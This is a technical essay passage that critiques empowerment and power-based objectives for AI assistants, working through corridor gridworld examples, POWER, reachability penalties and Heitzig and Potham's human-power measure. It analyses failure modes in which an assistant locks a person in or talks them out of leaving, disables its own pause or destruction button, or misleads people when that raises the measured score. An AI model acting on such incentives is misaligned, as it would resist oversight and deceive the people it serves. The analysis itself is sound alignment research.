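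The assistant therefore needs the learned values, and someone has to decide how to join them to empowerment. One possibility is to use the learned values u for the first T years and count empowerment once, at the end of that period:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,u(s_t) \;+\; \gamma^T c\,\mathcal{E}(s_T)$$

Game-playing programs do something similar when they search a few moves ahead and then judge the position by how many moves it allows. One advantage of this version is that the assistant is no longer rewarded at every step for keeping the person undecided. Another is that it would allow ordinary spending. If options are proportional to wealth, spending 1% of one's savings reduces empowerment by about 0.014 bits and spending 99% reduces it by 6.6, so the empowerment term counts little against buying dinner and heavily against a ruinous bet.

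However, the designer still has to choose T and the exchange rate c. A commenter on Cannell's essay noted that a cut-off set too early makes the assistant short-sighted, one set too late makes it hoard, and any fixed date causes odd behaviour around that date.

The division also applies empowerment to the decisions it suits least. The learned values cover choices like what to have for dinner, but having a child, choosing a vocation or taking a religious vow has most of its effects after T, when the assistant counts only how many options remain. Cannell is right that people's long-term values are harder to learn than their tastes in food. But long-term values are what distinguish a couple who want a child from a couple who don't, and replacing those values with a count of options removes the distinction.

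The claimed agreement between empowerment and values holds only as γ approaches 1, so human impatience is a further difficulty. Cannell expects people to become more patient as they live longer and understand the future better. He also partly accepts the criticism that, without safeguards, the assistant would erase the differences between a person and "the maximally longtermist version of you". People becoming more patient on their own would improve the approximation, but an assistant that made them more patient for that purpose would be changing them to fit the measure.

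Altruism causes a similar conflict, since people often give up options for someone else. Cannell concedes that maximising the empowerment of a single person could be "a tragic failure" and proposes empowering humanity, or agents in general. Adding up two people's empowerment justifies some gifts. If a mother goes from 16 options to 8 and her daughter from 2 to 10, the mother loses 1 bit and the daughter gains 2.3. But the same gift to a daughter who already has 100 options would lower the sum, and the sum gives no reason to protect a forest that nobody will ever visit. Cannell leaves open how to combine the empowerment of many people.

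### Fences, addiction and mistakes

People often restrict their own options for safety. They put gates at the top of stairs, design electrical sockets that hide live wires, and limit the sale of dangerous drugs. A critic gave Cannell these examples of disempowerment that most people want. He replied that they increase empowerment in the long run, since a fall can kill or disable, and committing in advance to avoid an addictive drug prevents a much greater loss of control.

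Whether that is right depends on how the calculation represents mistakes. Suppose a person at the top of the stairs has eight ordinary options, and a fall leads to a state with no options at all. Channel capacity ignores slips, so an unguarded staircase adds a ninth outcome and scores 3.17 bits, and a gate lowers the score to 3. The totals below assume instead that the person has a 1% chance each day of falling by accident.

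| Outer discount per day | Without a gate | With a gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.3 bits | 6 bits |
| 0.9 | 29.1 bits | 30 bits |
| 0.99 | 159 bits | 300 bits |

The gate is worthwhile once the outer discount exceeds about 0.85, so a longer horizon gives the sensible answer here. This result depends on the 1% figure, which describes how the person actually behaves. The critic argued that an assistant would need a model of human irrationality, which may contain most of the difficulty of alignment. Cannell answered that it would only need to use its own better model of the world, as a parent does for a child who doesn't understand the gate. But in these cases, a good model of the world has to include how likely the person is to fall down the stairs or become addicted to the drug.

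Heitzig and Potham's robot does use a model of human behaviour. They expect it to weigh the options a dangerous object gives a person against those the person would lose by using it for self-harm, and to supply the object only if harm were very unlikely. They offer this as a hypothesis, without a formal analysis.

They analyse a robot that waits before an irreversible act. A person wants A or B but gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the robot can commit to acting only after a set number of matching orders in a row. If the orders don't match, the person starts again. By their formula, the person's chance of getting what they want, reduced by 1% for each step of delay, is 89.1% when the robot requires one order, 96.4% for two and 95.8% for three. Two orders give the highest value, so the robot asks for confirmation once and then obeys.

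This delay serves the person, because the robot scores their chance of reaching the goal, and endless questions would reduce that chance to zero. The proof also sets the robot's own discount to zero, so the robot gains nothing by keeping the person undecided for longer. Heitzig and Potham note that a robot maximising channel capacity would have no reason to ask at all, since it ignores mistakes, and that with discounting it would obey at once. This holds if the robot scores the situation only once. If it earns a reward for the person's influence at every step, each question can add to its total, so it may keep asking.

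Empowerment can overstate a person's control even when they make no mistakes, because they may not know what their actions will do. Cannell points out that some sequence of keystrokes would give any of us control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. If we count every possible action sequence, the money is already ours, although nobody can work out the passwords. He suggests counting only the states a person could realistically reach. A commenter described an AI putting someone in front of a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. If the box has 20 switches and each of the 1,048,576 settings produces a different universe, the person has 20 bits of empowerment. But they can't tell which setting produces which universe, so their chance of choosing the one they want is about one in a million, and changing the horizon doesn't improve it.

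### Changing the person's mind

An assistant can keep a person's options open without locking the door if it persuades the person not to use them. In the corridor with a single outside state, locking the door gives the assistant 23.2 bits. If it leaves the door open and talks the person out of leaving, it gets 2.58 bits per step, or 25.8 in total, which is higher because the exit counts as an option even when the person doesn't use it.

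Steiner compared the effect to rivers that all run to the sea, and wrote that "Being in the ocean means forgetting where you started". Byrnes asked how the formula would distinguish an AI that spends Monday earning money for someone from one that spends Monday making them hungrier for power, if both leave the person richer from Tuesday on. Cannell replied that a superhuman AI would find it easier to create the wealth itself than to remake the person. Cannell also argued that the AI would have to preserve the person's identity and would have no incentive to change anyone's long-term goals.

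The last point holds for potential empowerment at a single moment, which depends on what a person could do, not on what they want. It fails once the assistant plans over time, because the person's wishes determine which options they will use up. Cannell allows that the assistant might have an incentive to change a person's discount rate. In the corridor, making the person postpone leaving indefinitely has the same effect as making them want to stay.

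*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations between people and AI assistants, defines empowerment so that a person with false beliefs about reality is disempowered, and an AI that replaces a person's value judgments with its own risks disempowering them, however good its intentions. By that definition, the persuaded person in the corridor has lost power, although their score in bits is as high as the model allows.

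The sharpest disagreement in the forum was about a considered wish to die. One commenter imagined living happily for 500 years and then deciding to die. Cannell accepted that an AI devoted only to that person's empowerment would never want them to give up, but argued that any well-aligned AI would also prevent suicide. He gave the example of a contented man who becomes suicidal because of a brain tumour. The man would have wanted protection before the tumour, and even afterwards he would probably choose a cure for his suffering if he could. Another commenter replied that several countries permit euthanasia, and that it is sometimes the moral choice.

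Cannell's example is persuasive because the man was content before the tumour changed his wishes, and a treatment might restore his earlier ones. The empowerment calculation uses none of these facts. A dead person has zero bits of empowerment, so the assistant would have the same reason to oppose the man with the tumour as to oppose a terminally ill patient with a settled, long-considered wish to die.

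## Do other measures of power avoid these flaws?

Empowerment measures how much a person can influence, regardless of what that influence is worth to them. Other researchers measure power by how well someone could pursue many different goals. Their measures handle several of the earlier counterexamples correctly, and one measure allows for human error and more than one person. But each measure has a discount factor, and the differences between the corridor's cells still vanish as that factor approaches 1.

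### POWER, an average over rewards

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* introduced POWER to explain why agents with very different rewards would tend to keep their options open. It is the average reward per step that an agent could earn from a state if it knew its reward function and acted optimally:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

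Here V* is the largest discounted total reward available from s under the reward function R, and the formula averages over a distribution of reward functions that the designer supplies. The formula leaves out R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, which keeps the value finite as γ approaches 1.

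In the corridor, suppose one cell, chosen at random, has a reward of 1 and the others have none. The best plan is to walk to the rewarded cell and stay there. If that cell is d steps away, the plan earns γ^(d−1) on this scale, and if the agent is already there, it earns 1. Averaging over the five cells gives

$$\text{centre: } \frac{3+2\gamma}{5}, \qquad \text{end: } \frac{2+\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3}{5}$$

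The centre leads by 0.80 to 0.58 at a discount of 0.5, by 0.96 to 0.89 at 0.9, and by only 0.996 to 0.988 at 0.99.

POWER gives sensible answers in the paper's counterexamples to empowerment. In the star, where n-step empowerment alternates forever, POWER converges. If each state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, the hub scores (0.8 + 0.5γ)/(1 + γ) and a point scores (0.5 + 0.8γ)/(1 + γ). The hub scores higher at every discount below 1, and both scores approach 0.65 as γ approaches 1.

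POWER also distinguishes the two versions of the student's choice between Paris and Rome. With the same kind of random rewards and a discount factor γ of 0.5, the student scores 0.667 if both jobs stay open and 0.617 if the city determines the job. This gap closes as γ approaches 1, because one year in a city then has almost no weight compared with a permanent job.

Whether POWER ranks A, with its four dead ends, above B, whose options double, still depends on the discount. Suppose B's doubling stops after ten steps, at 1,024 dead ends. A scores 0.80 at every discount, while B scores about 0.67 when γ is near 0 and 0.999 when it is near 1. A designer who prefers POWER to empowerment therefore still has to choose how far ahead to look.

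### Why POWER goes flat too

At the limit γ = 1, POWER is the average, over reward functions, of the best long-run reward per step. If an agent at s can reach s′ with certainty, it can go there and then do whatever an agent that started at s′ would do. The steps on the way don't affect the long-run average, so s is worth at least as much as s′ under every reward function. If the agent can also return from s′ to s with certainty, the reverse is true as well, so the two states have equal POWER.

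*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* proves this for any finite world, noisy or not, in which every state can reach every other with positive probability. In such a world, an agent that keeps trying to reach a state will eventually get there. With independent random rewards, every corridor cell's power approaches 5/6, the average value of the highest of five draws.

As with empowerment, scores still differ in the limit only where some moves are irreversible. If the corridor has a trapdoor over a pit, each corridor cell scores 6/7 and the pit scores 1/2.

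### What POWER has to assume

POWER's reward distribution lets a designer specify which differences matter, which empowerment cannot do. If every pattern of dust on the shelf has the same reward, the sixteen patterns add no POWER, and the four letters give more. But the designer has to know that people don't care about dust. A distribution in which only a dead end is ever rewarding gives that dead end the highest POWER.

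The paper addresses this by taking any reward distribution and considering every way of reassigning the rewards among the states. If one state's options include a copy of another's, at least as many of the resulting distributions favour the first state as favour the second. This result supports a claim about unknown agents with arbitrary goals, but it is less useful for an assistant, because the person it serves has particular goals.

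Leading someone to the state with the most POWER can also be a detour. In one of the paper's examples, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 0.75, and going north-east leads to one with 0.67. North-east is still the best first move for two thirds of reward functions, because it is the better route to two of the three final outcomes. The northern state has more POWER because it also gives access to the third.

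POWER also assumes that the agent acts optimally, so it treats every agent as able to pick a winning lottery ticket. The paper therefore proposes a version based on the best behaviour the agent knows. Its example has five final states, two of which require one exact action out of a huge number. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing about the world scores 0.5, one that can find the three easy states scores 0.75, and one that can find all five scores 0.83. This version would handle the box of 20 switches from the previous section, provided that the designer knows what the person knows.

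### Reachability as a brake on side effects

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, started from a different problem. A robot told to cross a room quickly may break a vase because nobody thought to mention vases. To discourage this, they measure how easily the robot could still bring about each state of the world:

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

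Here N is the number of steps the robot takes to get from state x to state y under the behaviour π. In the corridor, R is γ_r^d for a cell d steps away. When γ_r = 1, R is the highest probability of ever reaching y.

A count of end states gives a state full credit if the agent can be in it after exactly n steps, and none otherwise. Discounted reachability gives credit for reaching a state at any time, but less for reaching it later. It therefore avoids the problem with the star, and the credit for a state falls gradually with distance instead of dropping to zero at a fixed horizon.

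Krakovna and colleagues also don't reward the robot for reaching more. They subtract a penalty from its task reward, equal to a constant times the average loss of reachability compared with a baseline state s′:

$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y}\max\big(R(s';y)-R(s;y),\,0\big)$$

With a discount of 0.9 and the starting cell as the baseline, moving from the centre of the corridor to an end gives a penalty of 0.10. Moving from an end to the centre gives 0.04, because the end is now two steps away and gains elsewhere don't count. With no discount, both penalties are zero because the robot can always go back, but falling through the trapdoor gives 0.83 because five of the six states become permanently unreachable. So the undiscounted version, like long-horizon empowerment, registers only irreversible losses.

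The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. In one test environment, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. A robot that compares the world with its starting state takes the sushi off the belt, because eating is irreversible. The robot has no reason to interfere if it compares the world with what would have happened had it never acted. But with that baseline, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt puts the vase back afterwards, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing.

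The paper's remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing at that one step, and to follow both cases into the future so that delayed effects count. In gridworld tests, this baseline avoided both faults when combined with the average loss of reachability. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the robot could return to the baseline state, penalized breaking a hundred vases no more than breaking one.

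The stepwise baseline is attractive for an assistant because it does not penalize the assistant for letting a person walk out of the one-way door when the person would have left anyway. But R describes what the assistant could bring about, not what the person could. An assistant that locks the door and keeps the key can unlock it again, so the undiscounted penalty for locking someone in is zero.

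Rewarding an agent for having options, instead of penalising it for losing them, brings back some of the earlier problems. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, finds that rewarding a robot for remaining able to complete possible later tasks can also give it a reason to interfere with events around it.

### Counting the goals a person can attain

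Heitzig and Potham measure the person's abilities instead of the robot's. They describe a goal g as a set of states, and define a person's capability to attain it as

$$C_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_g(s')\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with a value of zero if the world ends before the person attains the goal. This is a discounted probability of success. Unlike discounted reachability, it uses a model of what the person would actually do if they had that goal, including mistakes, and of what other people and the robot would do. Because the robot's own behaviour enters the calculation, a door that the robot always shuts just in time no longer counts as an option.

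The person's power is then

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty and without delay has log₂ k bits of power. The exponent ζ penalises unreliability. Heitzig and Potham require it to exceed 1, so that a choice between two certain outcomes counts for more than a choice between two coin tosses. They recommend ζ = 2, partly because it makes the scores for complete control and no control symmetric around zero. With that value, a person scores −log₂ k if one of k outcomes is picked at random whatever they do.

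This preference can produce the wrong ranking. In the earlier choice between two rooms that a person can always enter and three that they reach 80% of the time, the three rooms serve a randomly chosen goal better. With ζ = 1, the new measure also ranks the three rooms higher, at 1.26 bits against 1. With ζ = 2, it gives them 0.94 bits against 1, so it wrongly ranks the two rooms higher, as empowerment does.

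The exponent also changes how the measure relates to empowerment. For a single decision by a fully rational person, with one goal per outcome and ζ = 1, power is never less than empowerment. For larger exponents, Heitzig and Potham prove only that power is at least

$$\max_{p(a)}\big[I(A;S')-(\zeta-1)\,H(S'\mid A)\big]$$

which subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. On the slippery floor, empowerment is 0.189 bits. Power is 0.585 bits with ζ = 1 but 0.170 with ζ = 2, so it is no longer an upper limit on ordinary empowerment.

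### The corridor, unrolled in time

The theory covers only worlds with a finite number of states and no way back to an earlier one. The corridor doesn't qualify, because a person can walk to the next cell and return. The usual fix is to include the time step in the state, so that "cell 3 at step 7" and "cell 3 at step 9" are different states, and to set a last step. The goal of being in cell 4 is then the set of all states in which the person is in cell 4, at any step.

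Suppose the person acts optimally, there is one goal per cell, and ζ = 2. A cell d steps away contributes γ_h^(2d). At a discount of 0.9, the centre scores

$$\log_2\big(1+2(0.9)^2+2(0.9)^4\big)=\log_2 3.93=1.98 \text{ bits}$$

and the end scores log₂ 3.43, or 1.78 bits.

| Person's discount | End cells (1 and 5) | Cells 2 and 4 | Centre (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 bits | 0.66 bits | 0.70 bits |
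| 0.9 | 1.78 bits | 1.93 bits | 1.98 bits |
| 0.99 | 2.26 bits | 2.28 bits | 2.29 bits |
| approaching 1 | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |

The centre leads at every discount below 1, as it did with discounted empowerment. As the discount approaches 1, every cell's score approaches log₂ 5, the value of long-horizon empowerment. The last step also acts as a horizon. With only two steps left, an agent in an end cell can no longer reach the two furthest goals and scores 1.30 bits, while the centre still scores 1.98.

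The choice between A and B also depends on the discount here. With one goal per state and ζ = 2, A scores higher when γ_h is below 0.5. When γ_h is above 0.5, B scores higher if its options keep doubling for long enough.

Choosing the goals raises the same difficulty as choosing the sensors did for empowerment. If each dust pattern counts as a goal, the shelf again gets 4 bits. Heitzig and Potham hope to extract a list of general human goals from language models, which would require no data about any particular person. Alternatively, they suggest making every state a goal and using a simple recursive formula to count possible continuations. In the unrolled corridor, that formula counts paths. At a discount of 0.9, each additional step before the end date eventually adds about 1.15 bits, because it allows more ways to pace up and down.

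*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, the 2025 version of the theory, also considers worlds in which people can return to earlier states. In these worlds, its equations may have more than one solution, so the theory could assign a person two different levels of power in the same world.

### Two discounts and a delay

Heitzig and Potham keep the inner and outer discounts separate. The person's discount γ_h acts as the inner discount and sets how much less a goal is worth the longer it takes to attain. The robot's discount γ_r acts as the outer discount and sets how much people's future power matters compared with their present power.

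The axioms from which they derive the formulas don't allow either discount to equal 1. A goal the person has not yet attained must score less than 1, because goals can become irrelevant while the person waits. For the robot, moving power from a later moment to an earlier one must count as an improvement. The axioms don't fix the exact values, so a designer can choose discounts so close to 1 that the corridor is practically flat.

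The measure accounts for delay. Someone locked in a room for a thousand steps has almost no power at a discount of 0.9, but would be counted as free under long-horizon empowerment.

Another axiom, delay invariance, requires that multiplying all of a person's capabilities by the same factor never changes which of two states gives them more power. This axiom is why the formula raises capabilities to a power. But no state in the model can meet its condition, because a separate axiom places every state in at least one goal. People have therefore always attained one goal already, and delay cannot reduce their capability for that goal. For example, suppose two people must wait fifty steps in a room, after which one can choose among four goals and the other between two. Being in the room counts as an attained goal for both, so at a discount of 0.9 each scores less than 0.001 bits. Without that goal,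 their scores would still differ by a full bit.

### Adding up people and years

For several people, Heitzig and Potham define aggregate power as

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

where a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. In an earlier example, an assistant gave its user 16 options instead of 4 and left a bystander with 2 instead of 4. The sum of their empowerment rose by one bit. With ξ = 1, aggregate power falls from 1 bit to 0.83, so this robot would leave the bystander alone. If two people have one bit each, no gain for one can make up for taking the other's last bit.

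Over time, the robot adds up a penalty for each moment:

$$L(s_t)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big]$$

Larger values of η make the robot prefer steady power to power that alternates between high and low, and larger values of ρ make it more averse to uncertainty. When all three parameters are 1, a person with k certain options adds 1/k to the total at each moment, and the robot tries to keep that total low.

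This way of adding up doesn't remove the incentive to stop people using their options. In the earlier example of the couple deciding whether to have a child, suppose their options are certain and there is no discounting. Over thirty years, the penalty is 5.2 for having the child now and 1.75 for having none. Over sixty years, it is 5.6 and 3.6. A plain sum of bits favoured the child over sixty years, but this formula does so only after about a century because it gives so much weight to the twenty restricted years.

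Locking in the person in the corridor still scores better. Suppose that being outside is a single state, that the person is as likely to want to be there as in any one cell, and that γ_h is close to 1. The penalty per step is 1/5 if the door is locked. If it is open, the penalty is 1/6 per step while the person stays and 1 per step once they leave. With γ_r = 0.9 and a distant end date, the total penalty is 2.0 for locking the door and averages 2.9 for leaving it open, even though the person has only a one-in-six chance of leaving. As before, a model with many places outside would reverse the result.

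The formula can also reward a robot for ending the modelled world early. This is a deduction from the equations, not a finding of Heitzig and Potham. Every moment adds to the total, however much power people have, and a larger total lowers the score. One person with 2 bits for ten steps gives a total of 1.63 and a long-term score of −0.70. If an accident immediately puts that person in a final state with no options, the total is 1 and the score is 0, which is better. A designer can prevent this by making every possible history run to the same date. Death at the start then gives a score of −2.70.

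The robot doesn't always pick the action with the highest score. It maximises softly, which means that it chooses better actions more often:

$$\pi_r(a)\propto 2^{\beta_r Q_r(a)}$$

Here Q_r is the long-term power that the robot expects after action a. With β_r = 5, the robot is 32 times as likely to choose an action that is one bit better. Heitzig and Potham want to keep β_r finite because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a strict maximiser could drive those to undesirable extremes. Keeping β_r finite limits the damage from the faults above but does not remove them.

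### What the robot would do

Heitzig and Potham claim many good consequences for their objective, with different kinds of support.

| Behaviour | Support |
|---|---|
| Limits the number of options it offers | Proof for one person making one choice |
| Asks for confirmation, then obeys | Proof for a robot that ignores later power |
| Commits itself to predictable behaviour | Proof for a perfectly rational person and a strict maximiser |
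| Allows pausing but prevents its own destruction | Calculation in a small model |
| Fetches a key, opens a door and moves aside | Simulation |
| Follows social norms, shares resources fairly, withholds dangerous objects | Informal argument |

Because this measure accounts for human error, it favours a limited number of options. A person who picks better actions with reliability β scores highest with about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options. For β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19, whereas a robot that maximised channel capacity would keep adding more. With 19 options, however, the person picks the one they want only 53% of the time, compared with 83% for five options. Anyone whose goal was among those five would therefore be worse off with 19.

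Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that gives a person 100 bits of power when active and leaves them 90 when paused. They find that, with γ_r = 0.99, the robot keeps its pause button working if the chance of someone pressing it is below about 1 in 11 per step. It disables a button that would destroy it unless the chance of anyone pressing that button is negligible.

The calculation contains an error that makes the robot look more willing to be paused than it is. For b bits, it uses b^(−ξη), but the definition requires 2^(−ξηb). With the correct expression and ξ = η = 1, the robot keeps the pause button only if the chance is below about 1 in 1,000, because losing ten bits of help means a thousandfold loss of options. A very useful robot would therefore rarely accept a pause.

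The only simulation appears in the 2025 version. A robot and one person share a small gridworld with a locked door, and every open cell is a possible goal for the person. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. Both discounts were 0.99. Opening the way helps at any horizon, as it did for the trapped people in earlier experiments, so the result doesn't test the choice of discount. The August 2026 version contains no experiments and leaves them to a later paper.

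Some of the informal arguments describe less welcome behaviour. A robot that does research for people might gain more power than it gives them, because it could understand findings that they couldn't. It might also give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if those beliefs led them to cooperate and so attain more of their goals. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether this is a fault, since the robot would mislead people only when doing so raised their power as the formula measures it.
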